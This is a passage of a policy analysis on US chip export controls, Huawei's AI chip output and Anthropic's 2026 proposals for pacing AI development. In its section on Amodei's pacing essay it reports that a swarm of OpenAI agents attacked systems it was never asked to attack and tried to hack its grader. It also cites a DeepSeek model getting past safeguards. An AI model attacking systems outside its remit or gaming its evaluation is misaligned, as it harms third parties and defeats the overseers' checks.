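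Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule's main provision. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Twelve million TPP is the combined score of about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner starts using them for Chinese customers above the limit.

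Suppliers must now ask whether a data centre's customers are Chinese and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule applies if someone else trains a model on the chips and supplies it to a Chinese company. Without that provision, a Chinese developer could have avoided the rule by hiring a foreign firm to do its training.

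Chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, unless the buyer is American. Malaysia and Singapore are the countries named in the Earthmade and ALX cases, so the requirement is aimed at smuggling as much as at rental. Nvidia had set its own limit earlier that month, telling data centres that 51% of their business had to come from customers outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole*. Under that limit, the owner of 100,000 chips could have rented 49,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 65 times the new federal limit.

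The rule will probably make it much harder to rent chips for large training runs, but it does less to restrict running finished models. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites and serve users from all of them, though it could not train one model across the sites without linking them. Services that recommend products or videos are exempt, although The Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that the exemption does not cover systems that contain generative models. BIS will judge licence applications case by case, as it does for the H200, so the rule's strictness depends on the officials who apply it.

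BIS now claims that the October 2023 rule prohibited these rentals all along, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. The claim is hard to reconcile with BIS's own guidance. BIS also supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers from Congress. A data-centre operator challenging the rule in court could cite both the guidance and BIS's support for the bill. One of the bills pending in December 2026 would write limits on remote use into law, making such a challenge harder.

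Operators that already served Chinese companies above the limit had 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, so the rule cannot have had much effect on existing rentals by December 2026.

### What the proposed checks would catch

Avellar and Grunewald reviewed ten methods that regulators could introduce within about a year to check on exported chips. They think each method could be evaded and recommend combining several.

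They rate on-site inspections as highly effective, but the Super Micro case shows how an inspection can fail. The defendants allegedly filled a site with non-working replica servers bearing the original makers' labels and serial numbers. One defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm while inspectors were there. Allen's testimony describes a similar trick, in which smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China. Inspectors can detect the replicas by switching the machines on, but they also need to know how many chips should be there. BIS has records of what companies shipped, but most data centres do not have to report what they hold now.

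Avellar and Grunewald also rate random return requests highly. An official picks a few chips and tells the owner to send them back at short notice, which an owner whose chips are in China cannot easily do. Nobody has used this method for export controls, and it only tests the chips that officials choose.

Location checks would be cheaper and could run all the time. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs and returns it. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. The difficulty is that honest replies vary in speed, and the checker has to accept the slow ones. A smuggler can use that slack to forward messages from an approved country to a chip somewhere else. Rajaraman and colleagues give the distance that a smuggler can hide as

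d = c × (T − T_min) / 2

where c is the speed of light in fibre, T is the longest delay the checker accepts and T_min is the shortest honest one. Each millisecond of slack hides about 100 kilometres.

In their simulations, an ordinary 5G connection left about 39 milliseconds of slack, enough to hide a distance of about 3,900 kilometres, which is more than the roughly 2,600 kilometres between Singapore and Hong Kong. Their design, which uses a faster type of 5G, cut the slack to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometres. But it requires a radio inside the chip's package and a private phone mast at every approved site, so it could not help with chips that Nvidia has already sold. They have tested it only in simulation, with one device per mast.

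Simpler versions use software, but the data centre's owner can switch off the program that Nvidia's existing monitoring service depends on. A check based on delay also cannot locate chips while they are on a ship or in a warehouse, which is often when they go missing. If a chip never responds, however, that is a reason to send an inspector.

Location checks would not have detected rentals, because a rented chip is where it is supposed to be. To detect them, regulators need to know who the customers are. Checks on buyers before a sale can uncover hidden Chinese ownership, as C4ADS's work on Megaspeed suggests, but they do not show what happens after the sale. An audit of how much computing power a provider sells to each customer fits the November rule best, and Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as moderately effective. However, a Chinese company that rents through a foreign front would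 look like a legitimate customer unless the auditor also traced its owners.

BIS, a small agency, has to do all of this work. The administration requested $450 million for it for the 2027 financial year. Avellar and Grunewald note that the agency's technology is outdated and do not expect that sum to be enough. The Super Micro case involves more than five times as much money. More staff would allow more inspections and quicker investigations, but BIS also has to license shipments to five more countries and review existing rentals by February, so new staff may spend much of their time on paperwork. Avellar and Grunewald therefore favour methods that exporters and independent auditors can carry out, though BIS has not yet set up a system to accredit the auditors.

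### The share of Chinese computing power

Epoch AI estimates that the 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up about a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025, counting only chips inside China. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million also includes chips rented abroad, and probably includes fewer smuggled chips, about 452,000. Replacing that number with Epoch AI's raises the total to about 3 million, of which smuggled chips are about 22%. Across Epoch AI's range of smuggling estimates, the share would be between 11% and 41%.

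Including the million or so rented H100-equivalents, smuggling and renting abroad together supplied about 55% of the computing power available to Chinese companies. That share came through gaps in the controls, although most of it was lawful, or seemed to be, when the companies obtained it.

Without those chips, Chinese companies would have had less than half as much computing power. By the simple lag formula, that would have added three or four months to the American lead, beyond the seven to nine months the formula gives for the chips they had. The lead actually lost was probably smaller, because some of these companies would have bought more H20s or Huawei chips instead.

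## China's own chips, 2025 to 2026

Chinese companies that could no longer smuggle or rent American chips would have had to buy Chinese ones, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. Huawei could not have supplied enough of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output has the computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia ships that year. Amodei's 2025 forecast that Huawei's chips would not soon be comparable to American ones has held up. It is too early to test his concession that China would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years, but Epoch AI expects Huawei's best chip to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. In January 2026, Amodei still put the United States "many years ahead of China" in chipmaking, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026).

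### What limits Chinese output

Lithography machines print a chip's circuits by shining patterned light onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells machines that use it. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, reportedly ordered one in April 2018, but the first Trump administration prevented the sale, as Allen told the Senate. SMIC therefore uses older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and prints each fine layer in several passes, which takes longer and causes more defects. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best mass-production process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, fits about 224 million into the same area with the process used for Nvidia's newest chips.

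The share of usable chips on a wafer is called the yield. If defects are scattered at random, the yield falls exponentially as the chip gets larger:

Y = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the chip's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone processor with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips would work, and AI chips are often about that large.

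This probably explains why Huawei moved to smaller pieces of silicon. Its best chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, contains two pieces of about 665 square millimetres each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, contains two of about 400. At the defect density in the example, this change would raise the yield from 18% to 35%, though Huawei does not publish its real yields. Smaller pieces also hold fewer calculating units, and the new chip is slower than the old one.

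A teardown of the 910C found silicon from TSMC and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei got around the export controls by ordering through a front company, and TSMC made nearly three million pieces of Ascend silicon for it in 2023 and 2024. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire says the weaker successor may be a sign that TSMC made most or all of the earlier Ascends and that Chinese factories are struggling to replace TSMC. Epoch AI makes a similar but narrower claim, that Huawei chose smaller pieces of silicon because it now depends much more on SMIC.

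High-bandwidth memory probably limits Chinese AI chip production more than silicon does. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would have enough capacity for Huawei by the end of that year. The United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, but Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks in the months before the rule took effect, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, used only about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025, with 30,000 forecast for the end of 2026. Chan disagreed in April 2026, arguing that factory capacity for advanced chips was the main near-term bottleneck. Other Chinese designers make both shortages worse for Huawei. Tom's Hardware points out that Cambricon, which planned to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, also needs SMIC's wafers and high-bandwidth memory.

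Poor software leaves a chip's processors idle while they wait for data, which limits how much of the chip's speed its owner can use. Epoch AI considers CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, to be years behind CUDA. Huawei's 950 makes switching from CUDA easier because it supports CUDA's programming style. Huawei said in September 2026 that its AI chips had 5,270 monthly active developers, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Nvidia counts its registered developers in the millions.

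### The newest Ascend chips against Nvidia's

Huawei sells the 950 in two versions with the same processor but different memory. The table gives computing power relative to the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

| Chip | Shipping from | Computing power (H100 = 1) | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 1 | 3,350 |
| Ascend 910C | 2025 | about 0.8 | 3,200 |
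| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | about 0.5 | 1,600 |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | about 0.5 | 4,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | about 3.4 | 8,000 |

The 950PR uses slower memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Huawei designed it for the first stage of answering a user, when the chip processes the whole question and calculation speed matters most. The 950DT uses faster memory, which is scarce but suits the second stage, when the model generates its answer.

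Tom's Hardware ranks the 950PR higher, between the H100 and the H200. The difference may come from the length of the numbers used in the calculation. The 950 can work directly with 4-bit numbers, which older Nvidia chips cannot, and it processes them twice as fast as 8-bit numbers. A company whose model works well enough with 4-bit numbers gets about the same speed from the 950 as from an H100 using 8-bit numbers. Chips can also perform worse than their specifications suggest. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers' finding that the 910C performed 60% as well as an H100, about a quarter less than expected from its calculating speed.

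Huawei's chips compare better with Nvidia's when price is taken into account. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000, because the Huawei chip has no authoritative price. At those prices, a dollar would buy the same memory bandwidth from either company, but about 3.4 times as much computing power from Nvidia. Huawei is therefore closer to Nvidia in running models than in training them.

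### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei makes up part of the difference by joining more chips into one fast network. Its CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 of the 910Cs through optical cables, while Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips in a single rack. According to Tom's Hardware, the Huawei system reaches about 300 quadrillion operations a second but draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia system. Nvidia lists its rack at 180 quadrillion, so Huawei's system is about 1.7 times as fast but uses more than twice as much electricity per calculation.

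China can meet this power demand more easily than most countries. Chan told a House committee that China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about four-fifths of it solar and wind. Optical links also fail more often than the copper cables used inside a rack.

Larger systems also make communication between chips harder. In Nvidia's rack, every chip can exchange data with every other at full speed. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, will join up to 8,192 chips and cannot guarantee full speed between all of them. It groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the whole system, so data between distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. Programmers have to keep the heaviest traffic between neighbouring chips.

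Mixture-of-experts models suit this arrangement because they can be spread over many chips that exchange very small messages. But Huawei has not published the figures outsiders would need to judge how well such a system trains a large model.

Huawei says it has shipped more than 1,000 of its smaller linked systems to over 370 customers. AsiaOne notes that the company did not say how many chips each system contains or name the buyers.

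### How many chips Huawei makes

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four. The table gives numbers of chips, with H100-equivalents in brackets. Most conversions count a 910C as 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 as 0.5. These weights reproduce Epoch AI's total for 2026.

| Source | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, June 2025 | 200,000 (up to 160,000) | – | – |
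| McGuire, central case | 400,000 (320,000) | 1 million (650,000) | 2 million (1 million) |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 (630,000) | 2 million (1.3 million) | 4 million (2 million) |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 (500,000 to 630,000) | 1.5 million (880,000) | – |

The Commerce Department gave the lowest figure while defending its controls, and a low figure made them look effective. McGuire also favours the controls, but he included a high estimate to show that his conclusion holds even then. Epoch AI sells no chips, though it has done paid work for OpenAI. SemiAnalysis sells research to the chip industry. According to The Decoder, it projected 805,000 Ascends for 2025, but McGuire cites it for only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips.

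Shipment data support the higher estimates. *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan) gives figures from the market research firm IDC. Huawei shipped more than 300,000 AI chips in the first half of 2025, already above the Commerce Department's forecast for the whole year, and 572,000 in the first half of 2026. It would need a much stronger second half to reach 1.5 million. Cambricon shipped about 100,000 in the same six months, a fifth of its target for the year.

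These figures also contradict the claim to the Senate by Anthropic's Chhabra that makers of American-designed chips probably produced a hundred times as many as Chinese makers. By Epoch AI's count, Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025, less than six times Huawei's output. Counting other American designers' chips would raise the ratio, but not close to a hundred. Nvidia's lead in total computing power is still large, about 25 to 1 in 2026, because its chips are much more powerful.

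Huawei's output also depends on foreign parts. Epoch AI estimates that about 430,000 of the 2026 chips use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory and another 80,000 use newly smuggled memory. Together, these chips account for about 44% of the year's computing power. Only 240,000 chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and the remaining 750,000 use slower memory. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

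The forecasts for 2027 are the weakest. McGuire assumed that Huawei would still be making the 950 that year, but in September 2026 Huawei announced that it would launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. Huawei plans to double performance with each generation, so a 960 should roughly match an H100, but a shortage of memory may prevent the company from making many of them. In Epoch AI's model, Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone would support just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Reaching McGuire's 2 million in 2027 would require a lot of smuggled or slower memory.

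The simple lag formula can estimate the American lead if Chinese developers had only Huawei's output and American developers had Nvidia's. At a ratio of 25 to 1, the lead is 13 months if effective compute grows twentyfold a year and 17 months if it grows tenfold. Epoch AI expects a ratio of about 100 to 1 in 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, which gives a lead of 18 to 24 months. Amodei's example of a two-year lead would become realistic only around 2028, and only if licensed sales, smuggling and foreign rentals all stopped. The calculation somewhat overstates the lead because it leaves out other Chinese chipmakers and Nvidia's customers outside the United States.

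The ratio could shrink again by 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's forecast for Nvidia in 2028. That would still be enough to give several Chinese developers a million chips each, the number Amodei wanted to keep from them, in the last year of the period he considered critical.

### Training models and running them

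Chinese developers run models on domestic chips much more often than they are known to train on them. One failed chip can hold up a whole training run, while a chip that fails when running a finished model interrupts only the users it was serving.

DeepSeek tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei sent engineers to help. According to Epoch AI, they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Press reports in August 2025 said that DeepSeek still planned to run the model on Huawei chips.

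Huawei engineers reported in 2025 that they had trained the company's Pangu Ultra models on thousands of its Ascend chips. Zhipu, a Beijing developer, said in January 2026 that it had trained an image-generating model entirely on Huawei hardware. These claims are plausible, and they show that large training runs on Chinese chips are possible. But Huawei wants to sell its chips, and Zhipu has been on the US Entity List since January 2025, which gives it a reason to advertise its independence from American suppliers. Neither example shows that one of China's strongest general-purpose models was trained entirely on domestic chips, and there is little public evidence of such a model.

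Developers rarely disclose every chip they used, and a company that trained on smuggled Nvidia chips has good reason to hide it. Epoch AI judges that Chinese developers increasingly use domestic chips but still choose Nvidia's when they can get them.

DeepSeek may change this. Yeniçağ's *DeepSeek ve Huawei yapay zeka çip tasarımında güçlerini birleştiriyor*, a Turkish report that relies on industry sources, says DeepSeek is helping Huawei design future chips and plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in one data centre. That would be about half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects in 2026, and equivalent to about 80,000 H100s, four times the number of Nvidia chips in the account of DeepSeek's fundraising meeting. The 950DT's fast memory suits running models, so the purchase would not show that DeepSeek had solved its training problems.

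### Did the controls create Huawei's market?

Nvidia held at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, according to Chan. In the first half of 2026 its share was 34%, and Huawei's was 28%. Huang blames American policy for the loss, which supports his case for being allowed to sell there. Chan, who doesn't sell chips, makes a more careful version of the argument. He thinks the controls slow Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking over the medium and long term. He says American restrictions, from those on Huawei in Trump's first term to the chip rules of 2022 and 2023, shocked Chinese leaders into making self-sufficiency a priority.

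Allen replies that China wanted self-sufficiency anyway. Its government had set out in 2014 to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030. China also came to dominate solar cells without American controls on the equipment, and its electric car makers advanced quickly with help from Tesla's suppliers. A review by Bernstein, an equity research firm, found that Chinese progress in each part of the chip industry depended more on how difficult the technology was than on how strictly the United States controlled it.

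One of Allen's examples supports both sides of the debate over whether the controls sped up China's replacement of American technology. In 2019 the Chinese memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people, some of them from its suppliers, to removing American technology from its factories, although no significant American controls applied to it. But it did so after Washington had cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, in April 2018, so fear of controls had the effect that critics attribute to the controls themselves. Allen concedes that the controls increased China's desire to replace American technology, but he does not think that desire alone sped up the replacement.

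Chinese companies' purchases after Washington reopened sales are the closest thing to a test of whether Huawei's market depended on the American bans. If it did, buyers should have returned to Nvidia. Many apparently wanted to, since sellers applied to ship 3.4 million H200s. But Beijing requires companies to get approval even for Nvidia chips that American rules allow, and it held the H200s back. Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44% in the first half of 2026, as Baptista and Pan report, while Huawei's rose by more than half.

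McGuire wrote in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Beijing then restricted the H200 as well, which counts against his reading unless Beijing was holding out for Blackwell chips. The restriction also counts against Huang's argument, because a government that limits imports of an American chip when Washington allows them is choosing to protect its own industry.

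The test is imperfect because Beijing had by then seen Washington repeatedly cut off Chinese companies and had little reason to trust that sales would continue. Nobody can observe how Beijing would have treated Nvidia without the controls.

The dispute also depends on whether demand or supply limits Huawei's sales. Eric Xu, one of its rotating chairmen, claims that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, by Huawei's own estimate. IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 show the opposite. Xu also said that Huawei has no plans for large-scale exports because demand at home exceeds what it can supply, according to Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report. If so, the 880,000 H200s that BIS approved would have taken few orders from Huawei, even though they roughly equal the computing power of its entire 2026 output.

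Huawei could still gain over several years, because developers who have to use Ascend chips find the faults in Huawei's software. Epoch AI thinks this could improve the chips faster than their specifications suggest, though it sees only the beginnings of this so far.

### Controls on chipmaking machines

A ban on chips takes effect with the next shipment, and Washington can reverse it as quickly, whereas a ban on chipmaking machines has little effect at first because factories keep the machines they have. Its effect grows as competitors move to better machines. Huawei launched a 7-nanometre AI chip in mid-2019, a year before Nvidia, when TSMC was still making Huawei's chips. In 2026 SMIC was still at about 7 nanometres, eight years after it ordered an EUV machine that it never received. TSMC plans to start production by 2029 on a process two generations ahead of TSMC's current best.

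Stockpiles similarly delay the effect of controls on parts. China's stockpile of 13 million memory stacks postponed most of the effect of the December 2024 restrictions until 2026. By then, the US government had reversed its policy on selling finished chips twice.

These controls last longer because machines are harder to replace than chips. Smugglers can bring in chips inside servers, but replacing ASML's machines means recreating the technology of its many specialised suppliers. SMIC has begun testing China's first advanced DUV machine, and Chan cites a Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, which is probably still years from commercial use. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese factories to have advanced lithography machines of their own until after 2030. Amodei has argued that a company with its own chips can keep training new models. He told ChinaTalk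 that this applies even more to chipmaking equipment, which produces chips for years.

Allen considers the controls on advanced machines the most important US export controls. He also argues that they cost equipment makers less than the companies' Chinese sales suggest, because the world needs a certain number of chips and somebody has to buy the tools to make them. ASML's finance chief told investors in 2024 that it bases its forecasts on worldwide demand for wafers, whichever country makes them.

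The controls have gaps. Huawei is building its own factories, and SemiAnalysis reported that American restrictions did not cover all of them. Huawei also plans to stack two layers of circuits in one chip, a technique it calls LogicFolding, so that it does not need finer circuits. The controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers. Besi, a leading maker of these machines, made 45% of its sales in China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year.

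Huawei has started by stacking phone processors, which are small and run cool. AI chips are much harder to stack because both layers have to work. At the defect density in Epoch AI's example, fewer than 2% of stacked pairs of 800 square millimetres would be usable. Huawei does not plan to stack an Ascend chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack its chips, whose circuits are already much finer.

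## How Anthropic proposed to spend the lead, and what it did, 2026

Chip controls can at most give American developers a lead. Amodei's argument also depends on those developers using part of it to make their systems safer, and in 2026 he and Anthropic returned to that idea in four essays, a policy paper and a rewrite of the company's safety rules. Their proposals changed during the year. In January Amodei wanted a lead so that democracies could build AI more carefully, in May Anthropic wanted one that kept growing, and in September Amodei proposed that the whole industry slow down. Anthropic withheld a model from general release for several months in the spring, and in November it announced that it had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

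The January essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, appeared six days after his Davos interview. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports his belief that within a year or two AI systems would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and work without supervision. He thought nobody could stop the technology, because if one company or country held back, others would carry on. But he thought a modest slowdown was possible. If democracies denied autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, they would gain a buffer to develop AI more carefully, and a common legal framework could manage the competition between their own companies. He had made the same argument, with figures, in his ChinaTalk interview. thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agreed with him about export controls but objected that he "affirms his commitment to racing" and rules out doing very much.

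### The lead condition in Anthropic's safety rules

A month later Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which sets out the safeguards the company should have in place before it trains or releases models with dangerous abilities. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards fell short. Semafor and Transformer reported that the version in force from 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

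Under this condition, whether Anthropic has to pause depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is. Suppose it finds that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon and that its safeguards would not stop them. Anthropic would have to pause if it were a year ahead of every rival, but not if OpenAI were six weeks behind, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

A serious argument for the change is that when a careful company pauses while its rivals are level with it, less careful companies set the pace, and the world may be no safer. In his *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei gave a different reason for avoiding rigid rules. He wrote that Anthropic had learned from its own policy that a fixed list of requirements can direct 95% of the compliance effort to things that matter little and miss some of the biggest risks. That is a good reason to revise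 the list of safeguards, but it does not explain why the duty to pause should lapse when a competitor is close.

Anthropic's policy concerns its own lead over a competitor, while export controls create a lead for the United States over China. Controls could produce the two-year national lead in Amodei's 2025 example and still leave Anthropic without a significant lead, because its closest competitors are American companies that can buy the same chips. Under the policy, Anthropic would then have no duty to pause.

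### A lead that keeps growing

Anthropic's paper *2028*, published in May 2026, sets out two scenarios for the American lead in AI. In the good one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones in 2028 and the lead is still growing. In the bad one, Chinese developers are only a few months behind. Anthropic estimated that the United States was at least several months ahead at the time. To reach the good scenario, it asked the government to act against smuggling, the use of foreign data centres, gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, and distillation.

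Anthropic argued in the paper that if Chinese developers are level or close behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It accepted that the China objection influences people and used it as a reason for tighter controls. As evidence that Chinese developers take less care, it reported that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese companies had published any safety evaluation results. It also cited tests by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common technique for getting round safeguards, against 8% for American models.

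These figures support the fear that a Chinese leader in AI would be careless, but they provide little evidence about whether a longer lead makes American companies more careful, which is the claim that matters for Amodei's argument. Anthropic offered no evidence for that claim, and three months earlier it had loosened its own pledge to pause.

The paper says a lead would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI and strengthen their position in talks with China about safety. It does not propose that any American developer slow down. Anthropic also argued that an advantage in chips compounds, because more chips allow more experiments, which produce better methods, and stronger models help build the next ones. If so, giving up a month early loses more of the lead than giving up a month later, so a country that reasons this way will always find it better to put off slowing down.

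In June, Amodei credited the chip controls with a major part in the American lead and asked for wider and tighter ones. He also went further on regulation, proposing that the government treat the most advanced AI models as it treats aircraft. Independent testers would check every model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. He did not say that the lead would make time for the tests. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* found "Cold War logic in AI clothing" in his plan for an alliance of democracies that shares chips among its members and denies them to everyone else.

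### Slowing down within the lead

Amodei first asked the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling powerful ones. Two developments had changed his mind. Since about the summer of 2026, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers they were never asked to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

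He proposed "pacing", in which companies would take enough time to make each model safe and outsiders would confirm that they had. He said this did not mean halting training or technical progress. First, each company would admit embedded evaluators, independent experts with the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

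Amodei tied this plan to the chip controls when he wrote that pacing within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian ...", a sentence quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. If US companies slowed down by more than that lead, he argued, Chinese projects would overtake them. He therefore wanted to keep the lead "as large as possible". According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asked for no sales of advanced chips to China, a crackdown on smuggling, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

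His numbers do not fit together well. He hoped that slowing down would win "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability. In November, he wrote that American companies were rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to his proposals. By his own rule, the Americans could slow down alone for at most a year, and doing so would use up the whole lead. A second year would require much tighter controls or for China to slow down too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that a slowdown would use up less of the lead than this calculation suggests.

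Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, doubts that the moment to slow down would ever come. In Washington, she asked people who wanted a longer lead before any slowdown how long a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the threshold depends more on fear of China than on measurements. Many Americans who accept that Chinese models are behind still see a hidden advantage in China's engineers, electricity or data, but she finds that none of these matters much to a slowdown while China is short of chips. Unless people face their fear of China, she argues, "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of development.

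Amodei has not kept raising the threshold. His example in 2025 assumed a 24-month lead, and Anthropic's paper in May set a goal of 12 to 24 months. By November he thought the existing lead, which he put at 6 to 12 months at best, was enough for reasonable precautions. No one in government has said how long a lead would be enough.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities the lead would be in, and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. He also sees a contradiction, since AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances may also be too powerful for the country that built it to control.

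### What Anthropic held back

By Amodei's account, Anthropic's largest sacrifice came before he proposed pacing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, reports his statement in October that the company had held its Mythos model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In April Anthropic gave selected partners a preview of Mythos but withheld it from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. A group on Discord got into the preview on its first day, according to Freedom Bunker. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone.

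Four months is a long time in this market, and Anthropic gave up sales, though the company is the only source for how much it gave up. But holding back a release does not by itself slow development of the next model.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its new model from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. He said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if the work was not far enough along by January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that he admitted smaller research projects had continued, which would make up for some of the lost time.

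Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from improving models to security and safety work, with more than 100 others to follow. It fixed over 18,000 security problems and put its most sensitive models on isolated computers. This work uses some of the lead but also protects it, because it makes the models harder to steal.

In the same essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Anthropic was already following weaker versions of them.

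| Subject | What Anthropic did by itself | What Amodei proposed for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | its own officer signs off before more powerful training runs | a legal duty before each frontier training run, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing | no general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better | tests by the government or licensed testers, with the power to block a release |
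| Embedded evaluators | admitted some | required |
| Wait before a new model helps to build the next | 14 days | 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Pace | next pretraining run delayed by at least six weeks | no more capable models unless matching safety standards are met |

Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei comparing the waiting period to a reactor's "control rod" that would keep automated AI research from accelerating out of control. The comparison is apt because the wait limits how often new generations of models can appear. If each generation must wait before it can help build the next, a 90-day wait allows at most four generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and Anthropic's 14-day wait 26. Training also takes time, so the real numbers would be lower.

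A two-week wait therefore hardly slows development while each generation of models takes months to build. It would start to matter if AI shortened that time to weeks, as Amodei fears. Older models can also keep helping with research during the wait, and Anthropic exempts safety work, so even a 90-day wait would set a developer back by less than 90 days.

In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI doing AI research. Even with all progress stopped for six weeks, a year at the doubled speed would bring about 1.8 times as much progress as a year at the old one (46 weeks × 2 ÷ 52). Freedom Bunker, which reports the finding, says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders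 cannot judge how solid the estimate is.

They cannot check the delay either. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to protect its weights from theft, and described it as a risk to investors. Five weeks later, Amodei presented the delay as an example for the industry. Tech Trenches nonetheless believes that the delay is real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

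### American rivals a few months apart

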